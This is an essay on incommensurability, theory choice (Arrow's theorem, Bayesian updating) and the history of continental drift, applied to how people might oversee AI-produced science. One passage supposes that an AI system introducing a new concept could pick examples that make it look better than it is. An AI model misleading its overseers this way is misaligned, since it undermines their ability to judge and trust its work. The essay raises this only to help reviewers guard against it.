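The best-known attack on incommensurability is Donald Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). Davidson remarked that Kuhn was "brilliant at saying what things were like before the revolution", and that he did it in the language we use after the revolution. If modern English can explain Aristotle's concepts, it is hard to see in what sense they are untranslatable. Hilary Putnam made the same complaint in 1981. Kindi's *A Reconsideration of the Relation Between Kuhnian Incommensurability and Translation* (2017) quotes him as saying that to call Galileo's notions incommensurable and then describe them at length is "totally incoherent".

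Davidson starts from the premise that we can't tell what anyone means without knowing a good deal about what they believe, or what they believe without knowing what their words mean. We can begin interpreting them only by assuming that they are right about most things. Suppose a friend watches a ketch (a kind of sailing boat) go by and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." If the friend has good eyesight and a clear view, we conclude that they use "yawl" differently from us, not that they have misjudged where the boat's second mast is.

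If we can interpret a whole language in this way, we have translated it and needn't say that its speakers have a different conceptual scheme. If we can't interpret any of it, we have no evidence that it is a language. Davidson concluded that we could never be in a position to judge that other people's concepts were radically different from our own.

Davidson's argument works against a wholly untranslatable theory, but Kuhn did not need to claim that any theory is wholly untranslatable. Sankey replies that translation fails only for part of a theory's special vocabulary, and that people can understand something they can't translate. Davidson granted that local breakdowns in translation make sense, because we can see them against everything we have translated successfully. Kuhn's position in 1990 required little more than such local breakdowns.

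Davidson also held that when other people seem to think differently from us, nothing can force us to decide whether the difference is in their concepts or in their beliefs. This makes an overseer's job harder, because a strange sentence in an AI system's paper might be a mistake or a true statement that uses a word like "yawl" in a new way. Davidson's remedy is charity, but the overseer can't assume that the claim under review is correct. They can be charitable about the rest of the paper, then check whether the system uses the word consistently in cases where they already know the answer.

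### Changing the meaning and keeping the reference

Another reply accepts that meanings change but denies that this prevents comparison. Sankey explains that Israel Scheffler, in *Science and Subjectivity* (1967), used the distinction between a term's sense and its reference, the thing it picks out. "The morning star" and "the evening star" differ in sense but both refer to Venus. If one astronomer says that the morning star has a moon and another says that the evening star has none, they contradict each other, even if they don't realise it. Likewise, two theories can conflict as long as their terms refer to the same things.

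Putnam explained how a word might keep its reference when theories change. On the causal theory of reference, people first attach a word like "gold" to some samples, and later speakers inherit the word from them. The word refers to whatever is of the same kind as the samples, even if everybody is wrong about what kind that is. Putnam argued that "water" already referred to H₂O in 1750, although no chemist then knew that water contained hydrogen and oxygen.

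Kuhn thought this worked well enough for gold but not for water. Chemists in 1750 still distinguished substances largely by whether they were solid, liquid or gas, and they considered being liquid essential to water, whereas H₂O includes ice and steam. When chemists decided in the 1780s that one substance could exist in all three states, they redrew the boundaries of most of their kinds, so "water" did not simply keep its old reference while they learned more about it. "Planet" changed its reference even more plainly. But these changes support incommensurability less than Kuhn might have wished, because people who disagree about what counts as water can still argue about what is in a particular glass, just as a follower of Ptolemy and a Copernican can both point to Mars. Sankey concludes that little is left of the case for incommensurability as far as reference is concerned.

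Philip Kitcher's *Theories, Theorists, and Theoretical Change* (1978) offered a more flexible version of the reply and applied it to "dephlogisticated air", Priestley's name for the gas we call oxygen. Priestley thought that burning released phlogiston into the air. Candles burned unusually well in this gas, so he concluded that it was air with its phlogiston removed, which could therefore absorb more. Since there is no phlogiston, his term seems to have referred to nothing, and everything he wrote about dephlogisticated air seems to have been false or meaningless.

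Kitcher answered that "dephlogisticated air" referred to different things on different occasions. When Priestley reported that he had breathed dephlogisticated air and found it pleasant, he was talking about the gas in his apparatus, which was oxygen, so what he said was true. When he used the term to mean air from which phlogiston had been removed, he referred to nothing. A modern chemist can work through Priestley's reports, decide how he used the term in each case, and compare the results with Lavoisier's.

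Kuhn replied in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983) that this is interpretation, not translation, and that a translation has to preserve more than reference. An example is the sentence "a candle burns longer in dephlogisticated air because that air can take up more phlogiston". Replacing "dephlogisticated air" with "oxygen" makes the first half a true report. The second half has no equivalent in modern chemistry, and if we leave it out, we lose Priestley's reason for expecting the result. Kindi describes the same problem with related words, since "principle" no longer has any meaning in chemistry and "element" has acquired new functions. A modern version of Priestley would keep most of his observations but lose the reasoning that connected them.

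Which of them is right depends on what the judge wants to know. Kitcher's method is enough to check whether a candle burns longer in the gas, but to decide whether Priestley was reasoning well, the judge has to follow the reasoning in Priestley's own terms. Someone who oversees an AI system will often want to know both, since a correct result from bad reasoning is a poor reason to trust the next one.

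Kitcher also had an advantage that the overseer lacks, because he already understood the newer of the two theories. He could tell when Priestley was referring to oxygen because he knew modern chemistry, and Putnam likewise knew that water was H₂O. A judge who meets a new theory knows only the old one, but can at least ask what the new terms apply to and have the author pick out the samples, the data or the measured quantities.

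### Learning the language

Kuhn changed his mind about how people on either side of a revolution come to understand each other. Kindi recounts that Kuhn, in his 1970 postscript, told them to recognise that they spoke different languages and "become translators". He later decided that they had to learn the other language, as a historian does with an old text, and that this "produces bilinguals, not translators". He thought that, with enough effort and imagination, a speaker of one language can in principle understand anything that someone can say in another.

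Kuhn described how physics students learn Newton's terms "force", "mass" and "weight". The students already have words for objects, places and speeds, and they learn the new terms almost entirely without definitions. Their teachers state the laws of motion and show them situations in which the terms apply, along with similar-looking ones in which they don't. Much of the learning consists of unlearning earlier ideas about motion. Aristotelians and children think a force moves a thrown stone but not a spinning top. To a Newtonian, forces act in both cases, and the only motion without a force is steady motion in a straight line. Kuhn still remembered the demonstration that helped him see this, in which a block of ice slid across a sheet of glass.

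Students learn terms and laws together, so people can use the same words in the same way after learning them differently. Kuhn imagined one student who learns "mass" from Newton's second law, *F* = *ma*, as a measure of how hard it is to accelerate a body, and later meets the law of gravity as an experimental finding. Another learns "mass" from the law of gravity, *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², and later meets the second law as the experimental finding. They agree about every ordinary problem. But if the moon strayed from its predicted path, the first student would be willing to change the law of gravity and the second to change *F* = *ma*, because each treats the law from which they learned "mass" as part of what the word means. Two reviewers who seem to use the same terms in the same way could disagree about an anomaly for the same reason.

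If Kuhn's description is right, an overseer faced with a new concept needs worked examples, including cases where the concept doesn't apply, and time to practise on them, because a glossary isn't enough. This takes a lot of effort but is possible, and chess grandmasters have already learned some new concepts from a chess program. The overseer also doesn't have to believe the theory. A historian can learn phlogiston chemistry well enough to judge which of two phlogiston chemists was more competent while thinking both were wrong, and a follower of Ptolemy could have learned to judge Copernican calculations without accepting Copernicus's theory.

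A more serious problem is that the overseer may have to learn the concept from the AI system under review. Kuhn's students learned from people who already used the terms correctly. When an AI system has introduced the concept, the system may be the only one that can use it fluently, and it could choose examples that make the concept look better than it is. The overseer should try the concept on cases that the system did not choose.

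Taxonomic incommensurability is therefore a weaker obstacle than its early critics feared, since a judge can overcome it by study. But the judge first has to notice it, which is harder when a familiar word has a new sense than when the word itself is unfamiliar, like "phlogiston". Kuhn argued that when Max Planck wrote of an "energy element" before 1907, he meant a portion into which he had mentally divided a continuous range of energy. Readers who knew the later theory took it to mean an indivisible quantum, so parts of his papers made no sense to them.

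When a passage made no sense to him, Kuhn took this as a sign that he was misreading it, and tried other meanings before he blamed the author. This was reasonable with Planck and Aristotle, since he had good reason to think that neither wrote nonsense. Someone reviewing many AI outputs will also find passages that make no sense, and many of those will be wrong. They can't learn a new language for each passage, so they have to decide which ones are worth the effort before they can understand them.

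## Formal models of choosing between theories when standards differ

Kuhn held that scientists can combine their criteria for choosing theories in many acceptable ways, and that they have no neutral way to choose among these. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, raised the possibility that no acceptable way exists. He treated each of Kuhn's five criteria as a voter who ranks the rival theories, and then applied Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting.

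### Criteria as voters

Suppose a judge has to choose between theories A, B and C, and ranks them on three criteria.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Scope | B | C | A |
| Simplicity | C | A | B |

An obvious method is to compare two theories at a time and prefer the one that does better on more criteria. This can produce a cycle in which theory A beats B on accuracy and simplicity, B beats C on accuracy and scope, and C beats A on scope and simplicity. Whichever theory the judge picks, another does better on two of the three criteria. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles among voters in 1785, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014). If the judge compares two of these theories and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins, so the result depends entirely on the order of comparison.

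In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that majority voting is not the only method with a problem. He asked what we should expect of any method that turns several rankings into one overall ranking. Okasha's version for theories has four conditions:

- The method produces an overall ranking, without cycles, however the separate criteria rank the theories.
- A theory that is better than another on every criterion ranks above it overall.
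- No criterion is a dictator, meaning one that settles the overall order of two theories whenever it favours either of them.
- The overall order of two theories depends only on how each criterion orders those two. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Arrow's theorem is that when there are three or more options, no method meets all four conditions.

The independence condition excludes many familiar methods. Suppose a judge uses five criteria and gives a theory two points for coming first on a criterion, one for second and none for third. The theories rank A, B, C on three criteria and B, C, A on the other two, so B beats A by 7 points to 6. Now suppose C turns out to be worse than A on those last two criteria, so that the ranking there becomes B, A, C. A and B are still in the same order on every criterion, but A now wins by 8 points to 7 because the judge has learned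 something about C.

Kuhn thought there were many good formulas for choosing between theories, so he could tolerate scientists using different ones. Okasha concludes almost the opposite, that every formula is faulty, and tolerating different formulas doesn't solve that problem. But scientists do choose between theories, and often seem to do it sensibly, so presumably one of the conditions doesn't apply to them.

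The theorem applies only when there are at least three theories, and most of Kuhn's examples have two, such as oxygen and phlogiston. It also doesn't prevent a choice when one theory wins by everyone's standards, as continental drift eventually did. Okasha thought that many ordinary choices are harder. For example, a scientist who finds that two things occur together has to consider three explanations: the first causes the second, the second causes the first, or something else causes both.

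A strict empiricist might accept a dictator, ranking theories by fit to the data and using simplicity only to break ties. This rule satisfies the other three conditions. But data contain errors, and a complicated enough curve can pass through every point, errors included, and then predict new points badly. Scientists who care about accuracy therefore have a reason to give up some fit for simplicity.

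### Scores and grades instead of rankings

Okasha preferred another solution, which he took from the economist Amartya Sen. Sen showed that voting methods can meet Arrow's conditions if they use more information than rankings contain. A ranking of theories leaves out how much better one theory is than another.

When scores on different criteria are added up, the winner can depend on the units used for each criterion. Suppose theory A beats theory B by two points on accuracy and loses by three on simplicity, so B has the higher total. If the judge had measured simplicity in units twice as large, A would have lost by only one and a half points on simplicity and won overall. Without a reason to prefer one unit, the total means nothing. The cautious and adventurous judges in the earlier example could add up their scores only because the example put every criterion on the same ten-point scale.

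The judge can sometimes compare theories without a common unit. If each score has a true zero, percentage differences are comparable, and the judge can multiply scores instead of adding them. Whatever the units, a theory with 10% less scope than its rival and 15% more accuracy then scores 3.5% higher overall, because 0.9 × 1.15 = 1.035.

Statisticians already use rules that combine simplicity and fit. The Akaike criterion scores an equation by taking the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the data and subtracting the number of adjustable parameters. A straight line has two parameters and a parabola has three, so the parabola scores higher only if it makes the data more than about 2.7 times as probable as the line does.

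Stegenga (2015), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, objects that such measures exist for only a small part of science. In the 1940s biologists disagreed about whether genes were made of protein or DNA, and neither theory had any parameters to count. Even Okasha doubts that anyone can say how much more fruitful one theory is than another. *Is Theory Choice Using Epistemic Virtues Possible?* similarly argues that this solution would require implausibly fine distinctions between theories. Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow’s Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, replies that he only claimed the solution works in some cases. That is true, but those are mostly routine statistical cases, which Kuhn was not writing about.

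Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, asks the judge for less than a numerical score. The judge grades each theory on each criterion with a word, such as "Good" or "Fair", and ranks the theories by their middle grade. Boyer-Kassem suggests grades that an astronomer might have given around 1600:

| | Accuracy | Consistency | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ptolemy | Good | Good | Fair |
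| Copernicus | Good | Bad | Very Good |

Both theories have a middle grade of Good. The tie-breaking rule favours the theory whose other grades are closer together, so Ptolemy wins. But if simplicity counts double, Ptolemy's middle two grades are Good and Fair, while Copernicus's are Very Good and Good, so Copernicus wins.

If theories are graded on each criterion instead of ranked, infinitely many methods of choosing between them satisfy conditions much like Arrow's. The suggestion is practical, since reviewers of grant proposals already grade this way. But it assumes that "Good" for accuracy is worth as much as "Good" for simplicity, which is still a rough comparison between criteria. The winner also depends on how the criteria are weighted, so Kuhn's problem of too many formulas returns. Okasha had expected this of any way around Arrow's impossibility result that relied on richer information.

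### Rankings that cannot occur

Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, questions the condition that a method must handle every combination of rankings. Voters can change their minds about candidates, but if Copernicus's theory uses fewer circles than Ptolemy's, no discovery could reverse that. New data can change only how well each theory fits. Morreau's simple model of science ranks seven theories by simplicity and by fit to the data. Counting ties, there are 47,293 ways to rank seven theories, so two criteria allow more than two billion combinations, but at most 511 of them can occur in the model.

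Okasha conceded that he had overlooked this. He replied that Arrow's result often still holds when many combinations are impossible, and that he knew of no theorem covering the case where one criterion's ranking is fixed and another's can vary. The economist John Weymark had found a partial answer for rankings without ties. Some methods meet the remaining conditions, but with these methods a single criterion alone decides the ranking of at least one pair among any three theories.

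Morreau also proved a result that limits his own solution. Suppose the judge's method treats all pairs of theories alike, so that the same pattern of wins and losses between a theory and its rival always gets the same verdict. If the theories are varied enough that every possible pattern of rankings occurs among some three of them, any such method that respects unanimity has a dictator.

A scientist who chooses once between a few theories can ignore this, since accuracy may deserve more weight in one field than in another. It matters more for an overseer who wants to apply one written standard to thousands of AI outputs and records only which output is better on each criterion. Recording how good each output is on each criterion would be an easy precaution.

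### Updating on evidence

Arrow's theorem concerns how to combine verdicts at one moment. Bayesians are more interested in how evidence should change a judge's mind. A Bayesian judge gives each theory a starting probability, called its prior, and revises it as results come in. For a theory T and a result E, Bayes's theorem gives

odds on T after E = odds on T before E × P(E if T is true) / P(E if T is false).

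Wesley Salmon offered a Bayesian approach as a reply to Kuhn in *Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes* (1990). Considerations such as simplicity can affect the prior probabilities that judges assign to theories, so their priors may differ widely. But if they agree about how probable each theory makes the evidence, the evidence shifts their probabilities in the same direction.

Suppose a judge gives a new theory odds of 1 to 999, or one chance in a thousand. An experiment then produces a result that is ten times likelier if the theory is true than if it is false. The odds rise to 10 to 999, which is a probability of about 1%. A second result of the same strength raises them to 100 to 999, or about 9%, and a third to 1,000 to 999, which is just better than even. Judges with other priors would respond to the same results as follows:

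| Starting odds | Starting probability | After three results | After six results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 10% | 99.1% | Over 99.99% |
| 1 to 999 | 0.1% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 1 to 999,999 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 50% |
| No chance at all | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Three more results would bring the third judge to 99.9% as well. This is an encouraging picture of scientific disagreement because a very sceptical judge needs only a few more good experiments than an open-minded one.

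After three results, though, one judge is almost certain of the theory and another still gives it one chance in a thousand, and neither has broken a rule. Kuhn could have said much the same. In Nola and Sankey's collection, John Worrall objected to Kuhn that we should be able to call some hold-outs mistaken. The same objection applies to a Bayesian who allows any prior. Stegenga adds that a judge who wants to derive the priors from criteria such as simplicity and scope must first combine those criteria, and so runs into Arrow's theorem again.

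The example also assumes that judges agree about the evidence. A judge who thinks each result is only twice as likely if the theory is true needs ten results, not three, to get from 1 in 1,000 to about even odds. The results must also be independent. If all three experiments relied on the same faulty instrument, they may count for little more than one. Finally, the judge has to understand the theory well enough to know what it predicts. A follower of Ptolemy who took Copernicus to mean that the sun goes around itself would be calculating the odds of a different theory from the one Copernicus proposed.

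### Theories missing from the judge's list

If a judge gives a theory a probability of zero, no evidence can raise it, because any multiple of zero is zero. Cromwell's rule, from the statistician Dennis Lindley, is to reserve probabilities of zero and one for logical falsehoods and logical truths. The rule is easy enough to follow for theories the judge has heard of, but Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, point out that standard Bayesian methods in effect give a probability of zero to any theory nobody has formulated yet, because the judge has already divided all the probability among the known theories.

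Their example is a food inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. The inspector assumes each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes proper precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests come out positive. The chance of this is one in ten billion for a careful kitchen (0.01⁵) and one in 3,125 for a careless one (0.2⁵). An inspector who started with even odds would now be more than 99.9999% sure the kitchen was careless.

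The inspector then considers that the test strips might be contaminated, which would make every test positive whatever the state of the food. The five results are 3,125 times more likely if the strips are contaminated than if the kitchen is careless. If the inspector would have thought contamination a thousand times less probable than carelessness before the meal, it is now about three times more probable. Results from contaminated strips provide no evidence about the kitchen, so the probability that the kitchen is careless falls to about 62%.

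The inspector was nearly certain at first because the list had only two explanations. The first calculation contained no mistake, and no new evidence has come in since. Priestley and Lavoisier were in a similar position when they tested oxygen with nitric oxide, because they had not yet thought of a new gas that would pass the test for common air.

The usual remedy is to add a catch-all hypothesis that none of the listed theories is true. The philosopher Abner Shimony discussed the idea in 1970, and in 1992 John Earman described how new theories could draw their probability from the catch-all. If the catch-all starts with 10% and each new theory takes half of what is left, the next three theories get 5%, 2.5% and 1.25%. Earman disliked that later theories get less just because they come later. He also doubted that this described Kuhn's revolutions well, in which the new theory is radically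 new.

Another drawback of the catch-all is that it makes no predictions. The odds example depended on the judge knowing how probable each result was if the new theory was false. But the new theory could be false because a theory nobody has thought of is true, and the judge can't know how probable that theory would make the result.

Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore represent the catch-all by a set of possible probability assignments instead of a single one. When someone proposes a new theory, the judge splits the catch-all into that theory and a smaller catch-all, and keeps the old theories' probabilities in the same ratio. For example, ignoring what remains in the catch-all, suppose a judge gave theory A a probability of two thirds and theory B one third. If the judge now gives a new theory 10%, A gets 60% and B gets 30%.

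This method lets old evidence support a new theory, as it did for the inspector. Scientists give a theory credit for explaining old facts. In 1915 Einstein's theory of gravity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades, and this counted strongly in its favour.

Under standard conditions, a Bayesian whose list of theories includes the true one will eventually make predictions that match it. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's method loses this guarantee because it is open to new theories. Someone can always devise a false theory that fits every result so far, and devise another when new results refute it. If each one gets full credit for the old results, the Bayesian may follow one false theory after another indefinitely. The paper fixes this by treating a new theory as if it had predicted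 past results exactly as well as the Bayesian did, so that it gains nothing from fitting them.

This repair is more useful to an overseer than to a historian. An AI system may be able to produce theories that fit the existing data much faster than anyone can test them, so it makes sense to ask for predictions about experiments not yet run and to give those the most weight. The rule would have denied Einstein's theory any credit for explaining Mercury's orbit, but that would only have delayed its success, because the theory also predicted how far starlight should bend as it passes the sun, and astronomers measured that in 1919.

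## Continental drift: a largely correct idea rejected for forty years

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass, which he called Pangaea, and had since drifted apart. His theory explained many known facts but predicted very little that anyone could measure. Most geologists rejected it in the 1920s, and American geologists were especially hostile. They accepted it over about a year, in 1966 and 1967.

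Wegener wanted to replace the nineteenth-century theory that the earth was cooling and shrinking, and that mountains were wrinkles in its surface, like those on a drying apple. In *Continental Drift*, the historian Naomi Oreskes describes three findings that had already discredited this theory by the early twentieth century. The folded rocks of the Alps and the Appalachians would have required an impossible amount of shrinking. Radioactive rocks turned out to produce heat, so the earth was not simply cooling. And measurements of gravity suggested that mountains float on denser material underneath, which is called isostasy.

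Isostasy made it harder to explain why continents on opposite sides of an ocean have similar fossils. The Austrian geologist Eduard Suess had supposed that the land between them collapsed and became ocean floor, but according to isostasy, that land would float because it was light, so it couldn't have sunk. Wegener agreed that the continents had once been connected by land, but proposed that they had moved apart.

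### What Wegener got right and wrong

According to O'Hara (2018), Wegener noticed in a new atlas in 1910 that the opposite underwater edges of Africa and South America had similar shapes. Others had noticed the match long before, and Pellegrini (2019), in *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, traces the idea of a split back to the mapmaker Abraham Ortelius in 1596. But Wegener collected far more evidence than his predecessors. Mountain belts and rock layers in South Africa seemed to continue in Argentina and Brazil. The two continents shared many fossil species up to a certain period and far fewer afterwards, and even the distribution of living earthworms suggested an old connection.

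Perhaps his most striking evidence came from ancient climates. Glaciers had left debris in South Africa, South America, India and Australia at a time when the northern continents were tropical. If the continents had always been where they are now, ice would have had to cover much of the southern hemisphere and reach India while the north stayed warm. Works in Progress' *On the origin of continents* (2026) adds that the oceans don't contain enough water for that much ice. If the southern continents had once lain together near the pole, one ice sheet would explain all the debris.

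Wegener also made serious mistakes. He thought the continents ploughed through the ocean floor like icebreakers, pushed by tides and by a weak force from the earth's rotation. In 1924 the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys showed that these forces were far too small, and argued from earthquake waves that the rock beneath the continents was too stiff to let them through. Wegener cited measurements that had Greenland moving away from Europe at ten metres a year, well over a hundred times faster than continents move. He also dated the final separation of Europe from North America to the last couple of million years. At the speeds measured since, 1.5 to 5 centimetres a year, the two continents would have moved at most about 100 kilometres apart in that time.

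A geologist who rejected Wegener's book was therefore right about the mechanism and speed of drift but wrong about whether the continents had moved.

### From the 1920s to 1967

American geologists largely decided against continental drift at a symposium in 1926. One of them, Rollin Chamberlin, complained that to believe Wegener "we must forget everything which has been learned in the last 70 years".

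Within a few years, the British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed a better mechanism, in which radioactive heat drives slow currents in the mantle, the thick layer of rock beneath the crust. The rock could be rigid when an earthquake wave passes through it and still flow over millions of years, much as pitch shatters under a hammer but spreads if left alone. Currents would rise under mid-ocean ridges, carry the continents sideways and sink at deep trenches. Geologists now accept that currents of this kind cause drift. Many geologists read Holmes at the time, but the opposition continued.

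In 1933 the American geologists Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis suggested another explanation for the fossils, in which narrow strips of land, like the isthmus of Panama, had at times risen to connect the continents and later sunk. The only evidence for these strips was the fossils they had to explain, and Wegener had already objected that such land would be too light to sink. The strips also didn't explain the matching rocks. American geologists still widely accepted the idea. A large survey of the evidence for drift, published by the South African geologist Alexander du Toit in 1937, had little effect in North America.

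The debate reopened in the 1950s because of magnetism. When lava cools, it takes on a weak magnetization in the direction of the earth's field, which is horizontal near the equator and steeper towards the poles. If the field resembles that of a bar magnet along the earth's axis, then

tan *I* = 2 tan *λ*,

where *I* is the angle at which the field dips below the horizontal and *λ* is the latitude. Lava that cooled 30 degrees from the equator should record a dip of about 49 degrees, wherever it is now. Using such measurements, Patrick Blackett's group in London concluded that India had moved 7,000 kilometres north in 80 million years, or about 9 centimetres a year.

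Keith Runcorn's group, also in Britain, first tried to explain the measurements by supposing that the pole had moved, not the continents. If so, rocks of the same age from every continent should point to the same pole. But the group's rocks from Europe and North America gave two different paths for the pole, a consistent distance apart, and the difference would disappear if the two continents had once been joined. Runcorn came to accept drift, but most geologists didn't. They knew little about magnetism, and the method relied on untested assumptions about the ancient field. It also gave a continent's latitude but not its longitude.

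Meanwhile the US Navy was paying for extensive research on the ocean floor because it wanted magnetic maps to help submarines navigate. Oceanographers found that the mid-ocean ridges form a system about 60,000 kilometres long, and that the sediment on the ocean floor is surprisingly thin. At present rates it would have built up in only about 260 million years, although the earth is 4.5 billion years old. In a paper he called "an essay in geopoetry", the American geologist Harry Hess proposed that new ocean floor forms at the ridges, spreads outwards and eventually sinks back into the mantle. Continents would then travel with the floor instead of having to plough through it.

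Hess's proposal became much easier to test when others combined it with the discovery that the earth's magnetic field reverses direction every few hundred thousand years or so. New rock at a ridge records the field's current direction and then moves away on both sides. If the floor moves 4 centimetres a year, a reversal that happened a million years ago should show up 40 kilometres from the ridge on either side. The ocean floor should therefore have magnetic stripes symmetrical about the ridge, with widths proportional to the time between reversals.

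Frederick Vine, a Cambridge graduate student, and his supervisor Drummond Matthews published this idea in *Nature* in 1963. The Canadian geophysicist Lawrence Morley had the same idea independently at about the same time, but *Nature* and the *Journal of Geophysical Research* both rejected his paper. The second journal replied that the idea was interesting but "most appropriate over martinis", as quoted in Lateral's *faultlines in geology*.

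Few people believed Vine and Matthews at first. Frankel, in *Plate Tectonics and Inter-Theory Relations*, describes how Maurice Ewing's group at the Lamont Observatory in New York, which favoured fixed continents, argued that the magnetic data were unreliable and did not fit the hypothesis. Then Walter Pitman, also at Lamont, examined several magnetic profiles across a ridge in the South Pacific. One of them, Eltanin 19, was almost perfectly symmetrical. A colleague reportedly called it too perfect and attributed it to electrical currents in the mantle. But the reversals it recorded also matched the sequence that scientists had worked out by two quite different methods. The profile made a great impression when the Lamont group presented it at a conference in April 1966.

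Lynn Sykes confirmed a second prediction that November. Cracks divide the ridges into segments that don't line up. If each crack had offset a once-continuous ridge, its sides should still be moving in the direction of the offset. The Canadian geophysicist J. Tuzo Wilson had pointed out that if new floor spreads from each segment, the stretch of crack between the segments should slip the opposite way. Sykes checked earthquake records and found the slip Wilson had predicted.

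By the spring of 1967, large numbers of American geologists were coming to accept continental drift, though Science News' *50 years ago, continental drift began to gain acceptance* shows that some still thought the evidence did not prove it. In 1967 and 1968, Dan McKenzie, Robert Parker and Jason Morgan described the earth's surface as a set of rigid plates, a theory that became known as plate tectonics.

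### Why American geologists rejected drift

Oreskes (1999), in *The Rejection of Continental Drift*, disputes the usual explanation that geologists rejected drift because Wegener had no plausible mechanism. She points out that they discussed several mechanisms in the 1920s and still rejected drift after Holmes had proposed roughly the right one. Acceptance in the 1960s did not depend on a mechanism either. James Gilluly, who had written a standard textbook and long opposed drift, accepted plate tectonics as about as well established as anything in geology, even though he remarked that nobody had a model of what drives the plates that anyone else would accept.

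Rachel Laudan (1981), in *The Recent Revolution in Geology and Kuhn’s Theory of Scientific Change*, also discusses why geologists accepted drift without a mechanism. She thought Wegener's problem was worse than lacking a mechanism, because any mechanism would have conflicted with the accepted view that the earth's interior is solid. But geologists had accepted isostasy, which also conflicted with that view, because the evidence for isostasy was overwhelming. The lack of a mechanism therefore seems to have made geologists want more evidence for drift, without ruling it out.

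Oreskes argues that American geologists rejected drift because it conflicted with how they thought science should work. One of their standards was the method of multiple working hypotheses. Thomas Chamberlin, Rollin's father, had urged geologists to weigh the evidence for several explanations at once so that they didn't grow too attached to one. Americans associated this method with democracy and free debate. Wegener seemed to start from a single grand theory and look for evidence to support it.

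Another standard came from a success in measuring gravity. John Henry Pratt and George Airy had different accounts of how mountains float. Pratt proposed that the crust reaches the same depth everywhere and is less dense under mountains, while Airy proposed that mountains have deep roots, as icebergs do. For a mountain range 3 kilometres high, Pratt's account requires the rock under the range to be about 3% less dense than elsewhere if the crust goes down 100 kilometres. Airy's requires a root about 17 kilometres deep if the crust is 2.8 times as dense as water and the mantle 3.3 times.

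The American geodesists John Hayford and William Bowie had used Pratt's version of isostasy to predict gravity's effects across the United States very precisely. But if continents move and collide, their crust should crumple and thicken, which Pratt's version, unlike Airy's, does not allow. American geologists kept Pratt's version and rejected drift.

The last standard was uniformitarianism, the rule that geologists should explain the past by what they observe in the present. They assumed, for example, that fossils of tropical animals came from places with a tropical climate. If moving continents had rearranged the world's currents and climates, the present might be a poor guide to the past.

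Fano and Macchia, in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties*, think that none of these standards justified rejecting drift. Data that fit Pratt's version of isostasy might fit Airy's too. On uniformitarianism, they use Stephen Jay Gould's distinction between assuming that the laws of nature stay the same, which science needs, and assuming that conditions on earth stay the same, which is a factual claim that may be false. Drift contradicts only the second assumption. They also cite the philosopher Ronald Giere's doubts about whether geologists followed the method they praised. Rollin Chamberlin listed eighteen objections to Wegener, but seemed more concerned with defending his father's theory of how the earth formed than with applying his father's method.

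Oreskes's explanation fits American hostility better than the rejection in general. Europeans were more receptive, but most did not accept drift either, and Jeffreys was English. The quality of the evidence probably explains much of the rejection. Works in Progress, drawing on the historian Henry Frankel, points out that geologists had no standard way of taking notes. Two geologists could record the same site very differently, so geologists relied on their own local rocks and on people they trusted. Wegener's case consisted mostly of resemblances between distant places that few of his readers had seen.

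Fano and Macchia use Bayes's theorem to try to settle whether the rejection was reasonable. They give drift a starting probability of only 5% to allow for the standards and for a general bias against change. Then they estimate how probable each piece of evidence would have been in the 1930s if drift were true and if it were false.

| Evidence | Probability if drift is true | Probability if drift is false |
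|---|---|---|
| Ancient climates | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Fossils | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Matching rocks | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Fit of the coastlines | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| No direct measurement of movement | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Gravity data that fit Pratt's version | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Multiplying down each column shows that the evidence as a whole is 81 times more probable if drift is true than if it is false. This raises the odds of drift from 1:19 to 81:19, a probability of 81%. Fano and Macchia conclude that geologists in the 1930s were not rational to reject drift and should at least have pursued it.

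They say that small changes to the starting probability make little difference, but the result is more sensitive to the other numbers. If each figure of 0.1 in the last column were 0.2, the probability of drift would fall to 35%. A geologist who found the sunken strips of land believable might reasonably have put the figure for fossils higher still. The numbers also come from people who know that drift is true. The calculation is a good argument that drift deserved more research, but only a weak one that geologists should have accepted it.

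### Whether it was a Kuhnian revolution

Several of the geologists involved thought they had been through a revolution of the kind Kuhn described. Wilson said so in 1968, and held that the essential change was in ideas rather than data or techniques. Allan Cox, an expert on magnetic reversals, thought the sudden acceptance of the theory fitted Kuhn's pattern "surprisingly well". Anthony Hallam, who wrote a history of the episode, described a "stabilist" paradigm giving way to a "mobilist" one, and suspected the stabilist picture of the earth had been the main obstacle to Wegener's theory.

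This view has some support. The geologist Tanya Atwater recalled that when McKenzie and Parker explained plates to her one night, scattered facts fell into place, and the effect was like an explosion in her head. But the review *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution* notes that none of these geologists mentioned incommensurability. They took from Kuhn the idea of a sudden conversion and left out the claim that the two sides lacked common standards.

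Ruse (1981), in *What Kind of Revolution Occurred in Geology?*, accepts that geologists went through something like a conversion but argues that their methods hardly changed. Before and after, they admired theories that explain many kinds of fact at once, and they tried to explain the past by causes that still operate. In Ruse's view Wegener failed to do the latter, since no known force could push one solid through another, while Hess did it carefully. Hess could have explained the thin sediment by supposing that the earth had expanded, but refused because nobody knew of anything that would make it expand. According to Ruse, the change was in the amount of information, most of which nobody had before about 1955. This continuity in methods would explain why many older geologists were able to switch, since they didn't have to give up their idea of good geology.

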